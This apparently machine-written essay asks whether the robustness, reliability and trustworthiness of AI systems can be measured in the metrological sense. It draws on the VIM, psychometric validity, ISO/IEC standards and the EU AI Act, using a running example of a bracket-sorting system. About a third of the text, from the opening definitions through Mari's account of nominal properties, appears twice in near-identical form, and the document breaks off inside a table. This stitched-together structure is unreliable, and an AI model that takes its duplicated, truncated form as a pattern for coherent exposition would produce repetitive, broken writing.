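# Can robustness, reliability and trustworthiness of AI systems be measured in the metrological sense?

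## What measurement means in metrology and psychometrics

Metrology is the science of measurement. Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures mental attributes, such as reading ability. Researchers in both fields have long debated what conditions a number must meet to count as a measurement. Companies, standards bodies and test laboratories now assign numbers to the robustness, reliability and trustworthiness of AI systems, and a metrologist could ask the same questions about these numbers as about a reading on a balance.

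Suppose a factory uses an AI system to sort photographs of aluminium brackets into sound and faulty. The supplier reports that the system is "92% robust", meaning roughly that it keeps working when the photographs get worse. The factory also weighs a bracket and reports 92 grams. Anyone who doubts the 92 grams can find out which property the number describes, how far off it might be, and how to check it in another building with another balance. The supplier's figure, however, could have come from several calculations. If the system sorts 960 of 1,000 clean photographs correctly, and 883 of the same 1,000 after a technician adds visual noise, dividing 883 by 960 gives 92%, while dividing it by 1,000 gives 88%. Doubling the noise or replacing it with fog may change both figures. For "92% robust" to be a measurement in the sense that "92 grams" is, someone must have settled, among other things,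 how the photographs are degraded and how the figure is calculated.

### The metrologists' definitions

The standard definitions are in the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM). The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) writes it for eight international organisations, including the International Bureau of Weights and Measures and the standards bodies ISO and IEC. The third edition, JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), is a lightly corrected version of a 2008 text.

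That edition defines a quantity as a property with a magnitude that a number and a reference can express. Mass is a quantity, and the gram is its reference here. The reference can also be a reference material or a measurement procedure instead of a unit, and this is the part of the definition most useful for AI testing. Steel has a Rockwell hardness only because engineers agreed to press a particular indenter into it with a particular force and measure the depth. Metrologists use the term "method-defined measurand" for a quantity that exists only relative to a stated test procedure. If Rockwell hardness can be a quantity, the lack of a natural unit of robustness does not by itself prevent a score on a fully specified noise test from being one.

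In metrology, measurement is the process of experimentally obtaining one or more values that someone can reasonably attribute to a quantity. According to the notes to this definition, measurement involves comparing quantities or counting things, and it requires a description of the quantity, a procedure and a calibrated measuring system. Because counting qualifies, a technician who finds 883 correct answers among 1,000 photographs has measured how many of those photographs the system got right. Measuring whether the system is robust is harder, because "robust" refers to more than those photographs.

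The measurand is the quantity to be measured. "The mass of the bracket" describes one adequately until the balance is precise enough to detect the bracket's film of protective oil. If the oil weighs 0.05 g and the drawing doesn't specify whether to include it, two careful laboratories can disagree by 0.05 g without either making a mistake. This is definitional uncertainty, and a better balance cannot remove it. The introduction to ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2007), which another publisher also issues, treats it as the minimum uncertainty a measurement can have, because a definition contains a finite amount of detail and so even the most refined measurement leaves an interval of values.

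That introduction also describes a change of philosophy. In the older "error approach", the aim was to get as close as possible to a single true value, and any difference from that value was error, part random and part systematic. In the newer "uncertainty approach", a measurement only justifies assigning the measurand an interval of reasonable values, and measurement uncertainty quantifies their spread. The factory might report 92.00 g with an uncertainty of 0.02 g. The main international guide, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), assumes that definitional uncertainty is negligible compared with the other components. That assumption is safe for a bracket once the question of the oil is settled. It seems untenable for the AI system, because the gap between 88% and 92% comes entirely from the definition, and testing a million photographs instead of a thousand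 would not change it.

Calibration connects the instrument to known values. The definition, which IAS's *Calibration lab definitions* (2022) repeats for the laboratories that this accreditation body assesses, has two steps. First a technician puts standards of known mass on the balance and records what it displays, with the uncertainties on both sides. A 100 g weight might show as 99.98 g. The technician then uses that relation in reverse, to get from a display to a result: at loads near 100 g, add 0.02 g. (AI researchers use "calibrated" for a model whose stated confidence matches its accuracy. "Confidence-calibrated" is a safer name for that.)

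The 100 g weight must itself be calibrated against a more accurate weight in a calibration laboratory, which has compared its own weights with those of a national institute. The chain ends at the kilogram, which has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant since 2019. A measurement result is metrologically traceable when an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations links it to a stated reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. AI texts often use "traceability" to mean keeping records of data and decisions. A supplier can have complete records of how it arrived at 92% even if no chain of calibrations links that figure to a reference.

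### How much structure a property needs

Masses can be compared by order, difference and ratio, so one bracket can be heavier than another, heavier by 10 g, or twice as heavy. Some other properties allow fewer of these comparisons, and metrologists disagree about which ones a property must allow to be measurable.

Ordinal quantities can only be ranked. The JCGM's examples in the third edition include Rockwell C hardness and a patient's own rating of abdominal pain from zero to five. Ehrlich, writing for the group that drafted the edition, states in *Overview and rationale of VIM3* that differences and ratios of such quantities have no physical meaning. A pain rated four is worse than a pain rated two, but we cannot conclude that it is twice as bad. Nominal properties, such as the colour of a paint sample or a person's blood group, have no magnitude and can only be the same or different. Under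 the third edition, ordinal quantities can be measured but nominal properties cannot.

The bracket-sorting system involves both nominal properties and quantities. "Sound" and "faulty" are labels, so each decision by the system concerns a nominal property and is not a measurement under the third edition's definition. The number of correct labels is a quantity. A robustness grade of "low", "medium" or "high" could be an ordinal quantity if a stated procedure puts systems in a consistent order.

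The measurement theorist Luca Mari, in *Toward a harmonized treatment of nominal properties in metrology*, starts from three features that people usually ascribe to measurement: it is an experimental process, it yields publicly trustworthy information, and the information is quantitative. Mari argues that the first two can hold without the third. Measuring a mass means comparing it with a reference set, the gram and its multiples and fractions, and reporting which member matches. Identifying a paint colour means doing the same with a different reference set, such as a card of samples. The only fundamental difference is how one constructs the set. Uncertainty and traceability both have counterparts for colours, since an examiner can state how often matches are wrong and can check the card against a master card. In both cases, sample A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A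 and C can be told apart, which makes it unclear what "the same value" means. Mari finds no better general remedy than assuming that this does not happen, and masses need the assumption as much as colours do.

One reason to distinguish measurement from labelling is that numbers with structure behind them allow mathematical analysis. The physicist Norman Campbell wrote in 1920 that the purpose of measurement is to bring such analysis to bear on the subject matter of science, and one cannot average blood groups or put them into an equation. Another reason is that people trust measurements, so people outside the traditional fields have a motive to call what they do measurement, as Mari acknowledges. Calling labelling measurement may lead people to trust it more than they should. The dispute does not matter for most AI scores, however, because they are nearly always counts or averages.

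## What measurement means in metrology and psychometrics

Metrology is the science of measurement. Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures mental attributes, such as reading ability. Both fields have long debated what conditions a number must meet to count as a measurement. Companies, standards bodies and test laboratories now assign numbers to the robustness, reliability and trustworthiness of AI systems, and we can examine those numbers as a metrologist would examine a reading on a balance.

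Suppose a factory uses an AI system to sort photographs of aluminium brackets into sound and faulty. The supplier reports that the system is "92% robust", meaning roughly that it keeps working when the photographs get worse. The factory also weighs a bracket and reports 92 grams. Anyone who doubts the 92 grams can find out which property the number describes, how far off it might be, and how to check it elsewhere with another balance. The supplier's figure could have come from several calculations. If the system correctly sorts 960 of 1,000 clean photographs, and 883 of the same 1,000 after a technician adds visual noise, its robustness could be reported as 92% (883/960) or 88% (883/1,000). Both figures may change if the technician doubles the noise or replaces it with fog. For "92% robust" to be a measurement in the same sense as "92 grams", someone must at least specify the calculation,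 the type and amount of degradation, the uncertainty of the result, and how others can check it.

### The metrologists' definitions

The standard definitions are in the International Vocabulary of Metrology, or VIM. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) writes it for eight international organisations, including the International Bureau of Weights and Measures and the standards bodies ISO and IEC. The third edition, JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), is a lightly corrected version of a 2008 text.

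A quantity, in that edition, is a property with a magnitude that can be expressed as a number and a reference. Mass is a quantity, and the gram is its reference here. The reference can also be a reference material or a measurement procedure, and this is the part of the definition most useful for AI testing. Steel has a Rockwell hardness only because engineers agreed to press a particular indenter into it with a particular force and measure the depth. Rockwell hardness is therefore a method-defined measurand, a quantity that exists only relative to a stated test procedure. If it can be a quantity, then the lack of a natural unit of robustness does not by itself rule out a score on a fully specified noise test.

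In metrology, measuring a quantity means experimentally obtaining one or more values that it is reasonable to assign to it. Notes to the definition add that measurement involves comparing quantities or counting things, and that it presupposes a description of the quantity, a procedure and a calibrated measuring system. Because counting qualifies, a technician who finds 883 correct answers among 1,000 photographs has measured how many of them the system got right. That count alone doesn't show that the system is robust, because robustness concerns more than those photographs.

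The measurand is the quantity one sets out to measure. With a precise balance, "the mass of the bracket" is an inadequate description of one, because it leaves open whether the mass includes the film of protective oil. If the oil weighs 0.05 g and the drawing doesn't mention it, two careful laboratories can disagree by 0.05 g without either having made a mistake. This is definitional uncertainty, and a better balance can't remove it. The introduction to ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2007), another publisher's edition of the same vocabulary, treats it as the lower limit of every measurement uncertainty, because a definition contains a finite amount of detail and so even the most refined measurement leaves an interval of values.

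That introduction also records a change of philosophy. In the older "error approach", the aim was to get as close as possible to a single true value, and any difference from that value was error, part random and part systematic. In the newer "uncertainty approach", a measurement only justifies assigning the measurand an interval of reasonable values, and measurement uncertainty describes their spread. The factory might report 92.00 g with an uncertainty of 0.02 g. The main international guide, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), assumes that definitional uncertainty is negligible compared with the other components. That assumption is safe enough for a bracket once someone has settled the question of the oil. It seems untenable for the AI system, because the gap between 88% and 92% comes entirely from the definition, and testing a million photographs instead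 of a thousand would not narrow it.

Calibration connects the instrument to known values. The definition, which IAS's *Calibration lab definitions* (2022) repeats for the laboratories that this accreditation body assesses, has two steps. First a technician puts standards of known mass on the balance and records what it displays, with the uncertainties on both sides. A 100 g weight might show as 99.98 g. The technician then uses that relation in reverse, to get from a display to a result: at loads near 100 g, add 0.02 g. (AI researchers use "calibrated" for a model whose stated confidence matches its accuracy. "Confidence-calibrated" is a safer name for that.)

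The 100 g weight must itself be calibrated against a better weight in a calibration laboratory, which in turn has compared its weights with those of a national institute. The chain ends at the kilogram, which has been defined since 2019 by a fixed value of the Planck constant. A result is metrologically traceable when an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations links it to a stated reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. AI texts often use "traceability" to mean keeping records of data and decisions. A supplier can fully document how it arrived at 92% without linking that figure to a reference through such a chain.

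### How much structure a property needs

Masses can be compared by order, difference and ratio. For example, one bracket can be heavier than another, 10 g heavier, or twice as heavy. Some other properties allow fewer of these comparisons, and metrologists disagree about which ones a property must allow to be measurable.

The values of an ordinal quantity can only be ranked. The JCGM's examples in the third edition of the vocabulary include Rockwell C hardness and a patient's own rating of abdominal pain from zero to five. Charles Ehrlich, who convenes the working group that maintains the vocabulary, explains in *Overview and rationale of VIM3* that differences and ratios of such quantities have no physical meaning. A pain rated four is worse than one rated two, but it cannot be said to be twice as bad. A nominal property, such as the colour of a paint sample, has no magnitude, so two samples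 can only have the same colour or different colours. Under the third edition, ordinal quantities can be measured but nominal properties cannot.

The bracket-sorting system involves both nominal properties and quantities. "Sound" and "faulty" are labels, so each decision by the system concerns a nominal property and is not a measurement under the third edition's definition. The number of correct labels is a quantity. A robustness grade of "low", "medium" or "high" could be an ordinal quantity, provided that a stated procedure puts systems in a consistent order.

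The measurement theorist Luca Mari, in *Toward a harmonized treatment of nominal properties in metrology*, starts from three features that people usually ascribe to measurement: it is an experimental process, it yields publicly trustworthy information, and the information is quantitative. Mari argues that the first two can hold without the third. Measuring a mass means comparing it with a reference set, the gram and its multiples and fractions, and reporting which member matches. Identifying a paint colour works the same way, with, say, a card of samples as the reference set. The only fundamental difference is how one constructs the set. Uncertainty and traceability both have counterparts for colours, since an examiner can state how often matches go wrong and can check the card against a master card. In both cases, sample A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A and C can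 be told apart, which makes it unclear what "the same value" means. Mari finds no better general remedy, for masses or colours, than assuming that this does not happen.

The case for keeping the line between measurement and classification is that numbers are more useful when they reflect a structure in what they describe. The physicist Norman Campbell wrote in 1920 that the purpose of measurement is to apply mathematical analysis to the subject matter of science, and one cannot average blood groups or put them into an equation. Another concern is that people trust measurements, which gives those outside the traditional fields a motive to call what they do measurement, as Mari acknowledges. The dispute is a little less pressing for AI scores than it looks, because most of those scores are counts or averages, and the dispute is about the labels they are computed from.

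The JCGM has wavered on the question while preparing a fourth edition of its *International Vocabulary of Metrology*. The second committee draft (2023) sorted properties by the comparisons they allow (ratio, difference, order, or only sameness) and still counted ordinal properties as quantities. The JCGM left the definition of measurement unchanged after consulting its member organisations and finding strong opinions on both sides. But it widened the definition of metrology to include the examination of nominal properties, reasoning that most national metrology institutes already do such work.

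ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), the draft that went out for a vote, drops the widening and keeps the existing definitions of "measurement" and "metrology". Ordinal properties remain quantities. Nominal properties get their own chapter with a parallel set of terms, so that one "examines" an "examinand" and reports an "examination uncertainty". One objection, which reached the JCGM through ISO, was that chemists and biologists already speak of qualitative measurement and that the new terms would probably confuse them. The working group answered that the scope of measurement is a strategic question.

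At the end of June 2026, ISO's catalogue still listed the third edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2007) as current and the fourth as under development. The JCGM agreed in January to put the new text to a six-month vote, according to the minutes of its *28th Meeting* (2026). The ISO and IEC ballot ran from 21 April to 14 July. Voters could request only editorial changes, and technical objections have to wait for a later edition. The third edition applies until the JCGM publishes the new text.

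The same minutes show that some of the basic vocabulary is unsettled. The two working groups failed to agree on a proposal to redefine uncertainty, in non-mathematical terms, as the doubt about the measurand's value that remains after measuring. About 900 people attended a webinar on the proposal in July 2025. Of the 450 who gave an opinion, two-thirds were in favour and half wanted more justification, which suggests that some supporters also wanted more justification. The committee kept the old definition. In November 2025 the group responsible for the GUM also held a workshop on AI, and concluded that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology and that uncertainty is relevant to AI classification.

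### From a reading to a value

Suppose the balance displays 91.95 g. The factory correctly reports 92.00 g after adding two corrections. The first is 0.02 g, because calibration showed that the balance reads that much low at this load. The second is about 0.03 g, for the buoyancy of air. The aluminium bracket displaces about three times as much air as the steel weights used to calibrate the balance, so it appears slightly too light.

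Philosophers of measurement have built a general account on cases like this. Eran Tal, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Measurement in Science* (2015), separates an instrument's indication, which is a fact about the state of the instrument, from the measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object. Getting from the indication to the outcome requires a model of how the object, the instrument and the surroundings interact. On this account, calibration means building, testing and correcting that model. Luca Mari, Mark Wilson and Andrew Maul extend the idea from physics to the human sciences in *Measurement Across the Sciences* (2021). They require that a result depend on the object and not on the surroundings or the instrument, and that it mean the same to everybody who receives it. The official vocabulary is compatible with these views. A December 2013 annotation to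 the online entry, JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement*, allows "experimentally obtaining" a value to include the use of models and calculations.

On this account, the sorting system's 883 correct answers are an indication, and the claim that the system is robust is an outcome. The model connecting them has to relate the 1,000 photographs to those the factory's cameras will take next year, and the technician's artificial noise to dust, vibration and failing lamps. A supplier that reports the share of correct answers as the system's robustness has either left out the model or assumed that all of these relations are perfect.

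The model-based account may be too generous, because anyone can write down a model, and every number with a model behind it might then count as a measurement. Checking whether a model is correct is also difficult. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, describes this problem in the history of thermometry. To check a thermometer's model, one would like to compare its results with the true temperature, but nobody knows the true temperature without a thermometer they already trust. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault partly avoided this problem by testing only whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when details of their construction varied. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed much better, so Regnault preferred them. Such agreement does not prove that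 a model is true, but a model can fail the test, which distinguishes it from a mere story about a number. Robustness testing is in roughly the position of thermometry before Regnault, with several instruments in use and no independent access to what they are supposed to measure.

### Constructs, indicators and scores

Psychologists have never had a standard unit like the kilogram, so they have thought harder than physicists about how to measure attributes that can't be observed directly. For example, an examiner infers reading ability from a person's answers to questions about a text. Psychometricians call the attribute a construct and the answers its indicators. Robustness is at least a candidate for a construct, because people infer it from how a system performs under conditions such as noise, blur and unusual lighting.

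In the oldest psychometric model, an observed score is the sum of a true score and an error. The true score is the average a person would get over endless repetitions of the test. Score reliability is the share of the variance in people's scores that comes from differences in their true scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.84, errors account for 16% of the variance, and the typical error is 10 × √0.16, or 4 points.

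Score reliability depends on who takes the test. Give the same test, with the same 4-point error, to a more uniform group whose scores vary by only 5 points, and the reliability falls to 1 − 16/25, or 0.36. The instrument is no worse than before. It has simply become much less useful for telling these people apart. A metrologist's uncertainty would have stayed at 4 points throughout, so the two fields' figures are not interchangeable. AI developers face the second situation whenever the leading systems bunch together near the top of a benchmark. (Engineers mean something else again by reliability: the ability of a system to perform without failure. That is system reliability, and a test with excellent score reliability can reveal that a system has very little of it.)

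A score can be repeatable and still be wrong. The balance without its buoyancy correction gives nearly the same reading every morning, 0.03 g too low. Psychometricians call this a question of validity, which they define in two rather different ways. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), from the American professional associations, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of the scores for a given use. *The Concept of Validity* (2004), by Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden, gives a simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

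The choice between these views affects when a robustness test counts as valid. On the first view, the noise test could be valid for choosing between two suppliers of sorting systems but invalid for supporting a claim about safety on the road. On the second, a "robustness score" is valid only if robustness exists as a single attribute that makes systems do well or badly across the various tests. If systems that handle noise well are no better than others at handling fog, there may be no such attribute.

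Someone could still add up the results, as economists do with prices in a cost-of-living index. Psychometricians would then call the results formative indicators, because together they define the index. Reflective indicators are instead effects of a single underlying attribute, as answers on a reading test are supposed to be. Either kind of total can be useful, but only a total of reflective indicators is meant to measure an existing property of the system.

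AI testers who find metrology too strict would face objections in psychometrics too. The psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that most of his colleagues fail to test whether attributes such as ability have quantitative structure at all. This is an empirical question, and counting correct answers does not settle it, because the count is a quantity even if the ability behind it has only an order.

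### Five conditions

Metrology and psychometrics together give five conditions for measurement. Most come from metrology, but invariance comes chiefly from psychometrics, although metrologists deal with the same problem when they correct for air buoyancy. The conditions are not equally strict. For instance, a purely ordinal attribute can satisfy the second, but its users then can't do some kinds of arithmetic with its values.

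1. A defined measurand. Two laboratories that read the specification would set out to find the same thing. For the bracket, this means a decision about the oil. For the sorting system, it means stating the task, the kinds and strengths of disturbance, the population of photographs, what counts as success, and whether to divide by 960 or by 1,000.

2. A known scale type. Whoever reports the number has to know whether the attribute allows comparison by ratio, by difference or only by order. The percentage of correct answers allows ratios, because it comes from a count. It does not follow that a system scoring 92% has twice the robustness of one scoring 46%.

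3. Invariance. Equal amounts of the attribute should yield the same expected score whatever kind of object is under test. Without the buoyancy correction, a steel bracket and an aluminium bracket of equal mass give readings about 0.03 g apart. In the same way, a system whose developers trained it on noisy photographs may beat an equally robust rival on a noise test.

4. An uncertainty budget. This is a table of every source of uncertainty, its size and how the sources combine. If the 1,000 photographs are a random sample, the luck of the draw alone puts a standard uncertainty of about one percentage point on the 88%. The harder entries are the ones that more photographs would not shrink.

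5. A shared reference. Results from different laboratories should lead back to something that they hold in common, which can be a unit, a reference material or an agreed procedure. Passing round the same 1,000 photographs is a start, but if some of the "faulty" labels are wrong, every laboratory will inherit the mistake and they will all agree.

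## What standards and test suites say they measure

Several AI standards define reliability, robustness and trustworthiness, and a supplier can cite them to back up a figure like "92% robust". Each definition is about a sentence long, and none specifies a measurand. This isn't a fault in itself, because a vocabulary only names a kind of quantity. A dictionary definition of "mass", for example, doesn't settle whether to weigh the bracket with its oil. Someone else has to write a specification that two laboratories could both follow, and it remains to check whether the test methods, laws and benchmarks that use these words contain one.

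### Reliability, robustness and trustworthiness in the vocabularies

Reliability has the most usable definition. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as an item's ability to do what its users require without failing, over a given time and under given conditions. A tester has to specify the requirement, the interval and the conditions. For the bracket sorter, these might be at most five wrong verdicts per 1,000 brackets, over one eight-hour shift, with the factory's own lamps, camera and belt speed. A reliability figure means little if any of the three is missing. For example, if the sorter has a 2% chance of breaking the requirement in each shift, independently of the other shifts, it has a 98% chance of meeting the requirement throughout one shift but only about a 30% chance of doing so throughout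 60.

NIST took this definition from TS 5723, a trustworthiness vocabulary that ISO/IEC (2022) issued for information technology in general. TS 5723 has two entries for reliability, because its editors sometimes kept several definitions of a term for different domains. ISO/IEC 22989, the main AI vocabulary, has a much looser one: "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". (*What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, collects this and related definitions.) The ISO/IEC 22989 definition doesn't mention a time interval or conditions, so the tester must supply them and also decide what "consistent" means. One tester might run the same 1,000 photographs through the sorter twice and count the verdicts that change, which would give a perfect score to a sorter that mislabels the same 40 photographs every time. Another might run the sorter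 for a month and count its failures.

A system is robust, according to ISO/IEC 22989, if it can keep performing at the same level "under any circumstances". No system can do this under literally any circumstances. A camera-based sorter, for example, can only guess when the lens cap is on. TS 5723 instead uses "a variety of circumstances", which a system could satisfy, but this wording also lets a tester choose easy circumstances. Under either definition, the tester has to decide which circumstances to test and how severe they should be, what kind of performance counts, and how much loss of performance to ignore.

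A sorter that gets 60% of clean photographs right and 59% of noisy ones has maintained its performance almost perfectly, so it counts as robust if robustness means maintaining performance, even though its accuracy is too low for a factory. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, describes robustness as high performance under a wide range of conditions. The same sorter isn't robust by that description. The first definition is about the change in performance and the second is about its level, so they describe different quantities.

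The standards also differ on how the attributes relate. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, makes robustness part of reliability, whereas TS 5723 lists the two separately as characteristics of trustworthiness. ISO/IEC 22989's examples of such characteristics include reliability but not robustness. A buyer therefore can't tell from the term "reliability score" whether the score includes robustness tests, such as tests on noisy photographs.

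Trustworthiness has the same definition in both vocabularies: the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The tester must specify who the stakeholders are and what they expect. The factory manager may expect few faulty brackets to reach customers, while the human inspectors may expect a reason for every rejection, and a system can meet one expectation but not the other. A note in ISO/IEC TS 5723 adds that verifiability includes measurability. So the definition presupposes that someone can measure whatever the stakeholders expect, but it includes no method for doing so.

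*Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023), co-written by a researcher at France's national metrology laboratory, concedes that trustworthiness can't be "measured" in the strict metrological sense, because measurement compares a physical property with a reference quantity of the same kind. That view of measurement seems too strict, since the metrologists' own vocabulary accepts a procedure as a reference and counting as measurement. The better reason is that the definition of trustworthiness doesn't pick out one property. Someone could fix a list of stakeholders and expectations for the bracket sorter and check each item, but a medical system would need a different list, so the two totals would share little beyond the name "trustworthiness".

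Researchers disagree about whether trustworthiness is an objective attribute of a system or a person's perception of it. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, notes that the wider literature uses the word in both senses. A laboratory would test the sorter to measure the attribute, but would give the inspectors a questionnaire to measure the perception.

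### A test method that leaves the test open

The ISO/IEC 24029 series, on the robustness of neural networks, is the natural place to look for a full specification. Part 1 surveys existing methods. Part 2 covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network has some property, for example that its classification of an image cannot change when every pixel varies by less than a stated amount. Part 3 covers statistical testing, which is closer to what most suppliers do. A draft of Part 3, circulated in December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), states at the start that the general goal of robustness involves "multiple related properties".

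Under this draft, testers must define and document the domain in which the system is meant to work. They must decide whether to test unusual conditions inside that domain or conditions outside it and, where the method needs it, specify how the system should respond to a disturbance. They then choose representative data and, before the test, set and justify a pass mark. In *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues complain that many AI prototypes are never given a clear operating domain, without which they think nobody can assess the attributes.

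ISO/IEC's draft contains no standard disturbance, dataset or pass mark. Each laboratory that follows it chooses its own and records what it did. In a Rockwell C hardness test, by contrast, every laboratory uses the same shape of diamond cone and the same force. The result of following the draft may well be a method-defined measurand, but each laboratory has a different one.

According to the draft, statistical testers define the kind of robustness they assess only implicitly, by choosing data that exhibit it. One of its examples is a speech recogniser meant for a population with equal numbers of men and women but used where 80% of the speakers are men. If it recognises 96% of men's sentences and 88% of women's, the same recogniser scores 92% on the even mix, 94.4% where 80% of the speakers are men, and 89.6% where 80% are women. A measurand for its performance therefore has to specify the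 population of speakers, including the proportions of men and women.

The draft also says that testers should use two of its methods only to compare models, not as absolute assessments of robustness. One estimates the smallest disturbance that would alter a network's decision, and the other analyses the curvature of the network's outputs. A supplier could use them to show that one sorter is more robust than another, but not to support the claim "92% robust".

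### Two laboratories, one definition

Suppose two laboratories test the bracket sorter against the definition in ISO/IEC 22989. They use the same 1,000 photographs with the same added noise, and each decides in advance to accept a figure of up to 8%.

Laboratory A measures the drop in correct answers. The sorter gets 960 of 1,000 photographs right when they are clean and 883 when they are noisy. The drop is 77, or 7.7% of the 1,000, and the sorter passes.

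Laboratory B counts the verdicts that the noise changes. The noise makes 90 right verdicts wrong and, by luck, 13 wrong verdicts right, so the number of right verdicts falls from 960 to 883. In total, 103 verdicts change, or 10.3%, so the sorter fails.

ISO/IEC's draft allows both methods, so neither laboratory has made a mistake. In the draft's terms, A assesses performance drop and B tests stability. The draft also accepts that organisational measures can provide robustness. A third laboratory could therefore test the factory's whole arrangement, in which the sorter passes doubtful photographs to a human inspector, and might find almost no loss.

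This is definitional uncertainty, and we can estimate it roughly. A buyer may know only that the supplier has expressed the sorter's robustness as a percentage. If the only open question is whether to divide 883 by 960 or by 1,000, the value lies between 88.3% and 92.0%. When only the limits are known, metrologists commonly treat every value between them as equally likely and divide the width of the range by √12. That gives a standard uncertainty of 1.1 percentage points, about the same as the sampling uncertainty from a sample of 1,000. If the strength of the noise is also open, and the sorter gets 940 right with half the noise and 780 with double, the possible values run from 78% to 98%, and the same rule gives a standard uncertainty of nearly 6 points.

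Even this calculation understates the problem, because it treats values of several different quantities as scattered estimates of one. A laboratory could determine each of these quantities quite precisely, so the solution is to specify more fully which one is to be measured.

TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), an annex on the European Defence Agency's website, cites ISO/IEC 22989 for reliability but adds its own tests. These cover performance on familiar and slightly unfamiliar data, detection of very unfamiliar data, the accuracy of the system's stated confidence, and resistance to adversarial inputs (inputs that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes). The annex lists failure rates under "dependability", although an engineer would look for them under reliability. If one laboratory followed the annex and another followed NIST's definition, both could report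 on the same system's reliability without running any of the same tests.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. The Act gives no figure for the appropriate level. Providers must state the system's levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the robustness for which providers have tested the system. Neither article requires providers to state how uncertain these figures are.

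The duty to name a metric is useful but doesn't define the measurand. One provider of screening software might count how often its system agrees with experienced recruiters. Another might count how many of the applicants its system recommended were still in the job a year later. Both could call the result accuracy and declare a metric for it.

Article 15's robustness requirement is that systems be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which providers may achieve with backup or fail-safe plans. The article covers adversarial inputs separately, under cybersecurity. So the same adversarial test counts as cybersecurity under the Act, as robustness in ISO/IEC's draft and as reliability in the defence annex. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, try to bridge this kind of gap between legal terms and machine-learning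 research.

Article 15(2) of the Act requires the European Commission to encourage "the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies" for accuracy and robustness, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. This implies that the methods for measuring what the Act demands still need work. However, the Commission must encourage them only "as appropriate", and providers do not have to wait for them.

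Harmonised standards were supposed to supply the details. Once the European Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, and its *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness as two of them.

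Standards work on accuracy and robustness has gone slowly. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, shows that a project on "Accuracy and robustness" began in May 2025 as Part 2 of a planned trustworthiness framework. By July 2026 Part 2 was about transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists parts on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on accuracy or robustness. On 4 August 2026 DIN opened a new project on robustness as Part 5, and a parallel DIN project covers accuracy as Part 4. Meanwhile, the Spanish AI supervisory agency AESIA had issued a non-binding guide to robustness that refers readers to the old Part 2.

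Standards for measuring accuracy are further along for particular kinds of system. CEN's *prEN 18281* (2026), a draft on evaluating computer vision, was open for public comment from March to May 2026. It covers quantitative metrics and sets requirements for implementing them. These requirements might at least settle questions like the choice between 960 and 1,000. ISO/IEC has a matching draft for systems that process language.

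EN 18286, the first harmonised standard to arrive, sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company can follow it to organise its testing well, but the standard does not specify what quantity to test.

An amending regulation gave providers more time by moving the main deadline for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The pressure to finish could still produce vague standards. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided, as an exceptional measure, that AI standards could skip the final vote after a positive public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that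 the committee then deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version. If the robustness standard takes this route, an expert who points out during the enquiry that it lacks a measurand will be too late to change the first edition.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) treats robustness as incomplete until someone specifies which aspect of performance should remain stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and where it operates. A standard for every kind of high-risk system arguably has to be general, and the planned European standards, which apply across all sectors, do not go into this detail. The paper therefore proposes several layers of standards, with the more specific ones adapted to the context. Physical metrology has a similar arrangement, with general rules on uncertainty and a separate procedure for each kind of hardness test.

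### A metric, an uncertainty, a reference or a process

NIST's framework is the only one of these documents that contains a general recommendation about uncertainty. It advises organisations to test AI systems with methods that have associated measures of uncertainty, and to compare the results with performance benchmarks. It leaves the choice of metrics to each organisation.

| Document | What it asks for | Metric | Uncertainty | Shared reference |
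|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 and 22989 | Nothing beyond consistent use of terms | None | None | None |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Evaluation against a list of quality characteristics | None fixed for robustness | None | None |
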